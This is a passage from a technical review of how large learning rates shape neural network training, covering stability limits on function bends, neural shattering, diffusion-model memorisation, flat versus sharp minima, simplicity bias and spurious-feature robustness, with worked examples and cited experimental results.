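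The two results can both be right. Tanaka and colleagues used small batches, and their network couldn't fit the wrong labels until the learning rate dropped. The branching experiment uses full-batch training, and its loss keeps falling at the edge of stability. Its wrong labels are also far rarer, at 0.5% of the data, and its learning rates differ by a factor of two instead of ten. The branching result is compatible with the idea that a high rate blocks memorisation only while it is too high for the network to fit its data.

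A high learning rate that still permits fitting can also actively favour exceptions. Whether it does depends on which examples control the sharpest direction, and the ImageNet result shows that wrongly labelled examples don't always benefit. The experiment measures how fast each group is fitted over a limited window, so it doesn't establish that the high-rate network memorises more by the end of training. When Kwag and colleagues split the run well after it had reached the edge of stability, the branches ended up much closer together.

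Their evidence about new data is preliminary, since each result comes from a single run. On images of cats and dogs, staying at the edge of stability made the network more resistant to small adversarial changes to boundary images when those images controlled the sharpest direction, but less resistant when the atypical images controlled it.

### Is gradient noise necessary?

The catapult and the branching experiment show that a high learning rate can change both the solution and the order of learning without gradient noise. On the separate question of accuracy, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* that full-batch training can match SGD on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 images at every step and reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Both methods used random data augmentation.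 With no randomness in training, the full-batch network still exceeded 95%.

Ordinary full-batch descent did not reach that result and produced sharp networks that neither trained nor generalised well. Geiping and colleagues needed more steps, strict limits on the length of the gradient and an explicit penalty modelled on the small-batch version of Barrett and Dherin's formula. That version penalises the mean squared length of the batch gradient, which is the gradient fluctuation in Xu and colleagues' analysis. This quantity equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the gradient noise. The penalty therefore steers the network toward weights where different batches would give similar gradients, although training itself contains no noise.

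So noise isn't necessary for high accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes in ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues replaced the noise's regularising effect with a penalty derived from that effect, which suggests the effect is useful. They also didn't examine which patterns the network learned first, so a full-batch network could reach the same accuracy while learning patterns in a different order from the one Li, Wei and Ma describe.

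A more direct test would repeat the patch experiment with full-batch descent, at a learning rate high enough that training oscillates but doesn't diverge. If the network still learned the patch only after the rate dropped, oscillation could explain the delay without any noise. The full-batch runs of You and colleagues can't settle this, because their rates may have been too low to cause lasting oscillation.

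## What a large step size rules out in the final function

With step size η, full-batch gradient descent can settle only at a minimum whose sharpness is at most 2/η. This limit applies to the network's weights, and many settings of the weights give the same function. For some networks, the limit also restricts the function itself, because no flat setting of the weights can produce too many sharp bends. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* for networks with a single input and one hidden layer of ReLU units.

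### From flat weights to few bends

Such a network computes

f(x) = β + Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖx − bₖ)

The function's graph is made of connected straight segments. Unit k bends the graph at the point where the unit switches on, changing the slope there by |vₖwₖ|.

With squared error and zero training loss, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average output gradient, that is, the average of ∇f(xᵢ) over the training inputs. The constant β contributes exactly 1 to this squared length, because raising β raises every output equally. Suppose that unit k is on for a share p of the inputs, and that these inputs have mean a and lie an average distance m beyond the bend. The unit then contributes

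p²(wₖ²m² + vₖ²(1 + a²)) ≥ 2gₖ|vₖwₖ|, where gₖ = p²m√(1 + a²)

A stable minimum therefore has 1 + 2Σ gₖ|vₖwₖ| ≤ 2/η, or

Σ gₖ|vₖwₖ| ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The learning rate η sets a limit on a weighted total of the function's bends. Raising η lowers this limit, and adding more units doesn't raise it. At η = 2 the limit is zero, so a network that fits its data perfectly must compute a straight line from the first training point to the last.

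The weight gₖ depends on where the bend is. Units facing in either direction can make the same bend, so the theorem uses the smaller of the two possible weights. For inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the weight is 0.14 for a bend at 0 and 0.00017 for a bend at 0.9, so the bend at 0.9 can be about 800 times as sharp for the same contribution to the total. Mulayoff and colleagues therefore expect trained networks to be smoothest at the centre of their data.

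### A zigzag through noisy points

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, but noise makes the labels alternate between 1 and −1 at 21 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1. A zigzag through every point has slopes of 20 and −20, so the slope changes by 40 at each of the 19 inner points. The weighted total of these changes is about 31. At η = 0.5 the limit on that total is 1.5, so η is too large for gradient descent to settle on the zigzag. It can do so only if η is below about 0.032.

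With 201 points in the same range, the function has ten times as many bends, each ten times as sharp. The total rises to about 2,900, and the highest possible learning rate falls to about 0.0003. A horizontal line at zero has no bends, but it misses every label by 1.

The formula above covers only networks with zero training loss, so it doesn't apply to that line. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to networks that leave some training error. The limit then rises by up to (R + 1) times the root-mean-square training error, where R is the size of the largest input. In the example, the limit for the horizontal line at η = 0.5 is 3.5.

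At stable minima, the gap between training and test error provably vanishes as the number of examples grows, however many units the network has. If the network also fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, it recovers that function at close to the best possible rate, except near the edges of the data. Fitting noisy labels perfectly requires a very sharp minimum.

This bound applies to the learning rate in use when training settles, so annealing relaxes it. In the patch experiment of Li, Wei and Ma, both networks finished training at the same learning rate. Even if the bound applied to such classifiers, it would be the same for both, so it couldn't explain why one did better. For an annealed network, the bound can matter only through what it prevents the network from learning before the learning rate is cut.

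A large step size can also rule out functions worth learning. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023) extend the bound to networks with many inputs and find that it describes well how solutions on MNIST change with the step size. They also construct a function that networks with one hidden layer can't approximate well at stable minima unless the step size shrinks toward zero, though a stable network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate sufficiently smooth functions at stable minima without the step size shrinking this way.

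### Neural shattering

With one input, a bend can separate only the leftmost or rightmost example from all the others. With more inputs, each unit switches on at a flat boundary, which may have a single example on one side. If the examples lie on the surface of a sphere, a boundary can separate any one of them from the rest.

A network can easily memorise noise at a flat minimum. For instance, it can fit 512 examples on a sphere of radius 1, with random labels of 1 or −1, if each example has its own unit that is on for that example alone and outputs its label. The examples' gradients then overlap only in the constant β, and with suitably balanced weights the sharpness is 1 + 2√2/512, or about 1.006. The minimum is therefore stable at any learning rate up to 1.98.

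In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use the term "neural shattering" for the case where each unit is on for only a few examples but can have large weights. Such a unit has a tiny p, and its weight in the bound, gₖ, contains p².

When inputs are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, stable networks still generalise with enough data, but their worst-case error can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 45 times as much data when d = 10, and more than 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100. Weight decay penalises large weights directly, even when a unit is rarely on. Solutions that minimise the loss with weight decay have a generalisation gap that shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data.

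In one experiment, Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained networks of 1,024 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function for 20,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5. As the number of input dimensions rose from one to six, the share of units still active on the data at the end of training rose from 0% to 65%. With more dimensions, training loss fell but the error relative to the true function rose, so the networks were fitting more of the noise.

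The effect was stronger with ten dimensions, 2,048 units and a learning rate of 0.9. Each unit was active for at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error relative to the true function was 1.105, about the same as the variance of the noise. A comparison run had an error of 0.055, but it used weight decay as well as a much lower learning rate of 0.01, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

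One test with five-dimensional inputs varied the step size while keeping the step size times the number of epochs at 10,000. At larger step sizes, more units were active for only a few examples, and the units that remained active had larger weights. In another set of five-dimensional runs, with less noise, a large step size gave a higher error than a small one. So the stability limit that prevents memorisation with one input dimension can fail to prevent it with five, and raising the step size can increase the error.

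### Which data a network can shatter

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) relates the strength of the limit to the half-space depth of the data. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat boundary through it can leave on one side. For points spread evenly along a line, the middle point has a depth of about a half, and only the outer 5% at each end have a depth below 0.05. On a sphere, every point has a depth close to zero.

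A unit that bends the function at a point of depth 0.05 has at least 5% of the data on each side of its boundary, so the stability limit constrains it. At shallow points, the limit constrains units only weakly. The generalisation bound therefore has two parts, one for the share of data at shallow points and one for the error of a well-constrained function on the rest.

If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional balls within a much higher-dimensional space, the guaranteed gap shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m and not on the dimension of the surrounding space. Experiments on artificial data showed the same dependence. Networks overfit high-dimensional random Gaussian inputs more easily than real data, which Liang, Cloninger and colleagues attribute to the Gaussian inputs lying close to a sphere. The guarantee is quantitatively weak, since even for m = 2, halving the guaranteed gap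 takes 256 times as much data.

In Li, Wei and Ma's proof, the inputs for the broad pattern P form a Gaussian cloud in many dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate almost any one of them from the rest. Stability alone therefore wouldn't make a network find the true direction w* instead of memorising the examples. The high-rate network finds w* because of the order in which it learns.

### Copying in diffusion models

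A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and teach a network to predict the direction from each noisy version toward its likely originals. A network that did this perfectly for a finite training set would generate copies of the training images, because those are the only originals in the set.

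In one dimension, let y = μx + σξ be a noisy version of a training point x, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The output that minimises the training loss is

s*(y) = (μx̄(y) − y)/σ²

Here x̄(y) is an average of the training points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced y. When σ is small, x̄(y) is almost exactly the nearest training point, so it jumps from one point to the other at the midpoint between them. For two points a distance of 1 apart, with σ = 0.1 and μ close to 1, the slope of s* is about −100 at each point and 2,400 at the midpoint. A network that memorises the training points perfectly must therefore learn a function with very sharp bends.

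*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large learning rate rules out this function, s*, for two-layer networks trained on one-dimensional data. If σ is small enough and the learning rate exceeds a certain multiple of σ², no stable minimum comes arbitrarily close to s*. The proof holds for full-batch gradient descent as well as SGD, so the effect comes from the step size, not gradient noise.

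However, the theorem guarantees only an extremely small distance from s*. This distance depends on a cap on the network's output weights. With the cap that Wu and colleagues suggest as a safe choice, it shrinks like σ²⁰, which is a factor of 10⁻²⁰ at σ = 0.1. The theorem rules out perfect memorisation but would allow a network to come close enough to s* to make near-copies.

Their experiments show a larger effect. With 20 training points in one dimension, networks trained at higher learning rates ended further from s*, and the same happened in ten dimensions. They also trained a diffusion model on 10 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian, using more epochs at lower rates. The generated points clustered around the training points at a rate of 0.05, but resembled new draws from the Gaussian at a rate of 2.

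Using a Gaussian target favours the high learning rate. A high rate pushes the network toward a linear function, and the best linear function generates a Gaussian fitted to the training data. For data that isn't Gaussian, a high rate could replace copies of training examples with poor samples. Wu and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee better samples.

Copying also weakened as the dimension rose to 400 with the learning rate fixed, the opposite of what neural shattering would suggest. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training points being farther apart in high dimensions. Another possible reason is that training adds fresh noise at every step, so the network has to be right throughout a region around each example, and a unit that fits one exact input may not be enough.

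Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested the idea on real images. They trained U-Nets, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 small enough for memorisation to occur. They used learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴, above which training diverged. They took memorisation to start when the loss on test images separated from the loss on training images, and they also counted how many generated images closely resembled a training image.

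Higher learning rates delayed memorisation and, before memorisation began, brought the distribution of generated images closer to that of real ones. Once memorisation started, the rate made little difference. The benefit therefore appeared during training, whereas the theory of stable minima describes only where training ends. The network could still eventually fit its data at all of these rates, which is consistent with the pattern for wrong labels and private text.

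The delay is also relative, because Marion and Wu measured training time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, adjusted for batch size and dataset size. A run with forty times the learning rate could start memorising later by this measure but after fewer actual steps. In addition, the networks were trained with Adam, while the theorem is about SGD.

Smaller batches improved the images too, but hardly changed when memorisation began on this adjusted scale. So avoiding copies and producing good images are partly separate problems. Marion and Wu think the main explanation for how models avoid copying is already known: the time until memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so large models usually finish training before then.

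### Is flatness the reason?

A simple argument links flatness to smoothness in networks of any depth. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a small change in x has the same effect as a suitable small change in W. If the output hardly responds to changes in W, it also hardly responds to changes in x, provided the weights aren't too large. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this connection to explain why flat minima generalise well. The argument doesn't rule out neural shattering, because the units involved have large weights.

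A function can be smooth even if the setting of the weights is sharp. Flat and sharp settings can give identical predictions, as in the model that predicts uv. The bound on bends allows for this because it rules out flat settings for functions with many sharp bends, but not sharp settings for smooth functions.

Flatness isn't sufficient for good generalisation either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) gives an example with smooth convex losses in which one minimum is perfectly flat in every direction out to a fixed distance but has a high test loss. A sharp minimum of the same training loss generalises as well as possible. Methods designed to seek flat minima can also end up with a high test loss in such problems, while ordinary gradient descent generalises well. This is evidence against flatness as a general explanation, but not against large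 learning rates, which may help for other reasons.

Schliserman and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper on sharpness by Andriushchenko and colleagues among those that warn against treating flatness as a universal predictor. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaur and colleagues, among others, for the claim that some flat minima generalise badly and some sharp ones generalise well.

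### Flatter minima that fail on long sequences

A recent experiment separates flatness from performance within the range of the training data. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained linear recurrent networks to predict the next observation in a sequence. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen. At each step, it multiplies the state by a matrix W₁ and adds the new input after multiplying it by a matrix W₂. A third matrix, W₃, turns the state into a prediction, so an input from i steps earlier enters the prediction through

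W₃W₁ⁱW₂

The networks trained on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps and had a hidden state of 128 numbers. With a state this large, every solution that minimises the training loss gives the same predictions up to the training length, but beyond it their predictions can differ by any amount.

Kamber and Parhi trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, starting from the same initial weights at each learning rate, and tested them on sequences of 10,000 steps. At rates of 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed below the edge of stability, and the networks came close to the best possible predictions. At higher rates, training reached the edge of stability and ended at flatter minima, but all of these networks failed on long sequences.

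The failure comes from repeated multiplication by W₁. A component of the state that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step almost vanishes after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 1.05 becomes more than 130 times as large. Among the runs at the edge, higher learning rates led to larger growth factors. When the prediction error grew without limit, it grew faster at higher learning rates.

The reason flatter minima should have larger growth factors isn't settled. Kamber and Parhi derive an exact formula for the sharpness of every solution and prove that solutions with any given growth factor can be arbitrarily sharp. To explain the link, they hypothesize but don't prove that the flattest solution with a given factor becomes flatter, or at least no sharper, as the factor rises. Large steps would then rule out only small growth factors.

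The result may not carry over to other architectures. Kamber and Parhi note that in earlier work on transformers, higher learning rates instead improved performance on longer sequences. But the example shows why flatness can be a poor guide outside the training data. If the training sequences end at step 16, the training loss doesn't depend on predictions at step 17, so its curvature can't directly penalise bad predictions there. Similarly, the bound for one-dimensional inputs doesn't limit bends beyond the outermost training points.

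### Measuring where training wanders

At the edge of stability, or with persistent gradient noise, the weights may never settle at a minimum. Tuci and colleagues therefore propose measuring the whole set of weights that training keeps visiting. Their measure, the sharpness dimension, depends on how a training step stretches or shrinks small differences between two copies of the weights.

The dimension is calculated by adding the logarithms of the stretching factors, from largest to smallest, and stopping before the total becomes negative. If the logarithms are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1, and including the third would make the total negative. The dimension is the number of logarithms added, 2, plus their total divided by the size of the next one, 0.1/0.4, which gives 2.25. The theorem bounds the worst generalisation gap anywhere in the set by a quantity that grows with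 the square root of this dimension. The bound also includes a term for how much the set depends on the particular training data.

For a network with 12,960 weights, trained on MNIST at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension predicted the generalisation gap better than the other measures tested. The largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a larger MNIST network, the sharpness dimension's advantage mostly disappeared when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained with a variant of Adam, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap. Sharper networks therefore tended to have smaller gaps. Versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations.

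These are correlations across training runs. Estimating the dimension also requires nearly the full range of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The theory assumes that the same update rule applies indefinitely, but when the learning rate drops, the stretching factors change and so does the set that training visits. The measure could describe a network before or after the drop, but it doesn't yet explain how a high rate early in training affects the final network after annealing.

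## Whether large rates favour simple features or useful ones

A limit on sharpness restricts how a function can bend but doesn't determine which features of the data the function uses. Networks tend to use simple features first even at low learning rates. In experiments that varied the rate, networks trained at higher rates have mostly relied less on spurious features. Many spurious features are simple, so networks should have relied on them more if high rates strengthened the bias toward simple features.

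### Simplicity bias at low rates

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They computed how much information the network's predictions give about the true labels, then how much of that information remains once the linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference, as a share of the first quantity, is the part the linear classifier explains.

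For example, suppose the network and the linear classifier each classify 75% of images correctly in a task with two equally common classes. The explained share is 100% if they make exactly the same mistakes, but about 24% if their mistakes are independent.

The researchers used four tasks, including telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained between 74% and 80% of the network's information about the labels. An equally accurate classifier with random mistakes would have explained between 2% and 52%. The network then outperformed the linear classifier but kept what it had learned in this phase, even after it had fitted all the training data.

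In these runs, Nakkiran and colleagues used plain SGD at small rates, 0.001 and 0.01, to follow the early phase closely. The runs therefore show a simplicity bias at low rates, but not whether a higher rate would strengthen it. The linear classifier also left a fifth to a quarter of the network's early information unexplained, so some of what the network learned early could still be the nonlinear, low-variety pattern that Li, Wei and Ma say a low-rate network learns first.

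The bias also appears in the statistics that networks use. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) found that networks learn differences between class averages before correlations and finer statistics. According to *Position*, later work found a similar progression in real data. Language models' predictions first resemble the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, then those of triples.

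### When the simple feature is the wrong one

A preference for simple features does harm if it stops a network from learning better ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with features whose simplicity they measured by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes. A linear feature needs one cut. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate along a line in five stretches.

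Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 more complex "5-slab" features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once made no difference. The same happened with 249 complex features, though networks trained without the linear feature learned the complex ones without difficulty.

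Image networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. The researchers made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, so a classifier using only that feature would be right 95% of the time. The other features, now 7-slabs, still predicted every label. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy and used only the linear feature, although the same networks reached 100% when trained without it.

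The default learning rates here were not especially low, at 0.1 on the artificial data and 0.05 on the stacked images. For the experiment with the unreliable feature, Shah and colleagues also searched over the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and no combination solved the problem. They caution that this doesn't rule out some form of SGD solving it.

They also prove a version of the result for a feature much like the pattern Q of Li, Wei and Ma. This feature takes three values, with the middle value belonging to one class and the two outer values to the other. Each input also has a linear feature and many noise coordinates. After a few steps, the network has learned the linear feature, but its weights on the three-valued feature have hardly changed.

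In the proof of Li, Wei and Ma, by contrast, a low-rate network learns Q first. The difference probably comes from the noise. Their Q has its own part of the input, with nothing else in it, so a few examples are enough to learn it. In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the same noise surrounds both features, so the bent feature doesn't have this advantage.

### Spurious cues at higher rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate directly. In most of their datasets, a simple cue predicts the label for nearly all training examples, while a more complex core feature predicts it for all of them. A small share of examples contradict the cue, such as a three in the colour that usually marks sevens. In the artificial test sets, the cue carries no information about the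 label.

They trained fully connected and convolutional networks, three sizes of ResNet and a Swin Transformer (a transformer-based image network). All but the Swin Transformer trained at a constant rate until they classified every training example correctly, so the low-rate networks among them can't have done worse merely because they had fitted less of the data.

The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy across learning rates for one network on each dataset. Accuracy generally rose with the rate.

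| Dataset | Spurious cue | Examples that contradict it | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether a short string has an odd number of ones | 10% | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | A second digit beside the first | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A digit joined to a photograph | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
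| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Type of image damage | 10% | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |

In the parity data, the core feature is also a parity, but of a longer string. Results were similar on an artificial dataset of moons and stars, in which the cue was the object's position.

The size of the benefit depended on the network. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 3 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. On MNIST-CIFAR, the fully connected network scored about 35% at every rate, even though Barsbey and colleagues raised the share of contradicting examples to 25% to make the task easier for it.

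The Swin Transformer started from pretrained weights and was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict gender, and hair colour was the spurious cue. Accuracy on the worst-performing group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates and was better at high rates. The birds-and-backgrounds task gave similar results. So a high rate can still help when a network is pretrained and uses an Adam-type optimiser, at least when the data contain spurious cues.

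*How the rate compares with other settings.* Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings for ResNet-18. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the network classifies poorly, and ASAM steers training towards flat minima. The table gives the best test accuracy for each setting.

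| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 regularisation | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 regularisation | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| L2 regularisation at a high rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

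On accuracy alone, a large learning rate does only slightly better than most of the alternatives, and on Double MNIST it does worse than two of them. Barsbey and colleagues base their case on its consistent results across several goals, including how much accuracy a network keeps after losing many of its units. Batch size and momentum also change the noise or the effective length of the steps, so it isn't surprising that they come close. ASAM's poor result on MNIST-CIFAR is some evidence that flatness alone doesn't produce the benefit.

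Many methods for countering spurious features depend on how networks learn by default. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that some rely on networks learning spurious features faster, and others on these features having simpler representations. The results of Barsbey and colleagues suggest that papers on such methods should report the learning rate, because it alone can change accuracy by about 50 points.

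### Hidden cues in ordinary photographs

Barsbey and colleagues argue that high rates may help on ordinary image datasets for the same reason. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could contain spurious cues that nobody planted, such as typical backgrounds. The researchers looked for such cues using attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at low rates tended to use backgrounds, colours and textures, while those trained at high rates more often used the outlines of objects.

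For this comparison, they chose images that most high-rate networks classified correctly and most low-rate networks got wrong, so the contrast may be stronger than on typical images. They therefore also measured how widely the attributions were spread over the image, and used software that separates objects from backgrounds to measure what percentage fell on the background. Both measures indicated that networks trained at higher rates used backgrounds and textures less.

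The pattern also held at a larger scale, for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. This check is useful, but the evidence is indirect. Backgrounds can be informative in the test set too, and a network might attend to them less because it has learned the objects better. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the backgrounds and measure how much each network's accuracy falls.

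### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues argue that a network learns the cue early whatever the learning rate, and that a high rate then causes it to rely on the cue less. In their explanation, the weights grow quickly at high rates, and so do the logits, the scores the network gives to each class before converting them into probabilities. Larger logits make the network more confident, so when it relies on the cue, it is confidently wrong about the examples that contradict the cue.

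With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit of the right class minus that of the wrong one. In a batch of 100 examples where the cue indicates the wrong class for 10, a network that uses only the cue might give a logit of 1 to the class the cue indicates and 0 to the other. Then m is 1 for 90 examples and −1 for the other 10. Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves every predicted class the same but changes the losses.

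| | Logits scaled by 1 | Logits scaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on an ordinary example | 0.313 | 0.0067 |
| Loss on a contradicting example | 1.313 | 5.007 |
| Contradicting examples' share of the total loss | 32% | 99% |
| Their share of the total gradient on the logits | 23% | 94% |

The next step strengthens the cue at the smaller scale, where the ordinary examples contribute most of the gradient, and weakens it at the larger scale, where the contradicting examples do. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that as the scale k grows, the ratio of the loss on contradicting examples to the loss on ordinary ones grows like k·eᵅᵏ, where α is the unscaled margin on the ordinary examples.

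The two pushes balance when the scale is log 9 (about 2.2). If only 2.5% of examples contradict the cue, the balance is at log 39 (about 3.7). Small steps on the cue alone would bring the logits toward this level and hold them there, so exceeding it requires something else. The proof assumes the larger scale rather than deriving it from the learning rate, and Barsbey and colleagues rely on earlier work for the link between high rates and fast growth. A step that overshoots the balance would have a similar effect, much as oscillation produces lasting errors in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*.

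In the experiments, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from contradicting examples at any point in training. This supports the explanation but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would be to raise the learning rate while holding the logits at a fixed scale. If the benefit of a large rate disappeared, the growth of the logits would be a likely cause of that benefit.

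It is also unclear why the large gradient should damage only the spurious part of the network. A second proof addresses this by assuming that the network divides into a core part and a spurious part, with the core part already settled. In one high-rate run on Colored MNIST, nearly all the units that mainly responded to the digit's shape after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while many of those that mainly responded to its colour had stopped doing so. This fits the assumption, but the evidence is a single comparison between a high-rate and a low-rate network.

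This explanation may account for why the search by Shah and colleagues failed. In most of their datasets, no training example contradicts the simple feature, so relying on it causes no mistakes. In the dataset with the unreliable feature, relying on it does cause mistakes, but only on examples where the feature's value is close to zero. Its average size is 0.05 on those examples and 0.55 on the rest, so a network that relies on it will have low confidence when it is wrong. Scaling up the logits then increases the influence of the mistakes much less. Training on the stacked images with different shares of contradicting examples, including none, would show whether this is the reason.

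A network also can't at first distinguish an image that contradicts a cue from a mislabelled one. The contradicting images share a core feature that the network can learn, while randomly mislabelled images have no such feature in common. If a dataset contained both, confident mistakes on the mislabelled images could push the network away from useful features. Barsbey and colleagues didn't test this combination.

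### How high the rate should be

In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates were usually better, up to the rate at which training failed. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found instead that only a narrow range of initial rates gives the best final network.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues kept the effective learning rate constant. Many networks normalise their activations, so doubling the weights in a layer may leave the output unchanged. A step of the same length then changes the output less when the weights are large, so the effective rate falls as they grow. To prevent this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues modified ResNet-18 so that its output depended only on the direction of its trainable weights, and kept the weights at a fixed length throughout training.

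They trained this network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, then for another 200 at a low one. Training fell into one of three regimes, depending on the first rate. At low rates, training converged and the network fitted its data. At intermediate rates, the loss stalled on a plateau, and at very high rates the network did no better than guessing. The convergence threshold is the lowest rate at which the plateau appears.

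Runs that started just above this threshold reached the highest final accuracy, better than any run that started below it, and their accuracy hardly depended on which low rate followed. Runs that started near the top of the plateau range lost this advantage. Averaging the weights from several consecutive epochs instead of lowering the rate led to the same conclusion.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also examined the minima that these runs reached. They took a network trained at an initial rate just above the threshold and continued training it separately at two different low rates. The two resulting networks had similar weights, and error barely rose along the straight line between them. When the initial rate came from the upper part of the plateau range, the resulting networks were further apart, with a barrier of higher error between them. The researchers suggest that the best initial rates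 take the network into a region that contains only good solutions.

The threshold depends on how long the network trains. Some constant rates that had stalled within 200 epochs converged when given up to 20,000, and reached about the same accuracy as the two-stage runs. But the time needed rose so steeply with the rate that Sadrtdinov and colleagues think a constant rate can't reach the best result in any realistic training time.

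Starting with too high a rate also does little harm if the rate then comes down gradually. With an added stage just above the threshold, between the very high rate and the low one, the network recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Ordinary schedules that lower the rate in several steps pass through the best range, so practitioners don't need to locate it exactly.

The two studies are compatible on this point. Most of Barsbey and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy at a constant rate, so they trained below the convergence threshold that Sadrtdinov and colleagues define. The latter also found that accuracy rose steadily with the rate in that range. So a high rate can reduce reliance on a spurious cue even when it doesn't prevent the network from fitting its data.

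The two groups may differ more on how long the high rate has to last. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 at various points. The networks gained almost all of the benefit even if the rate had finished falling by step 1,000, which is two epochs at their batch size of 100. Andriushchenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks kept improving with longer plateaus. If Barsbey and colleagues' runs spent little time on a plateau, the two groups may have measured different benefits of a high rate.

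### Sixteen equally useful features

To see which features each initial rate favours, Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a dataset in which all the features were equally simple and equally useful. Each input had 16 features. Each feature was a point in the plane, and the side of a bent line it fell on gave the label. They trained a small network on 512 examples and ran the experiment 50 times, using five random starts for each of ten random datasets.

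They then tested the networks on one feature at a time, with the other 15 set to positions on the bent line, where they carry no information. Networks trained at low rates scored about equally on all 16 features and learned none of them reliably. At rates just above the convergence threshold, networks scored much higher on one feature than on the rest, though that feature could vary from run to run. At still higher rates, the networks learned all the features poorly.

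This concentration peaked at the same initial rates as final accuracy and lasted after the rate came down. On these data, the best initial rates improved accuracy only slightly over rates below the threshold. One possible reason for the benefit is that 512 examples are enough to learn one feature well but not all 16, though the experiment doesn't test this.

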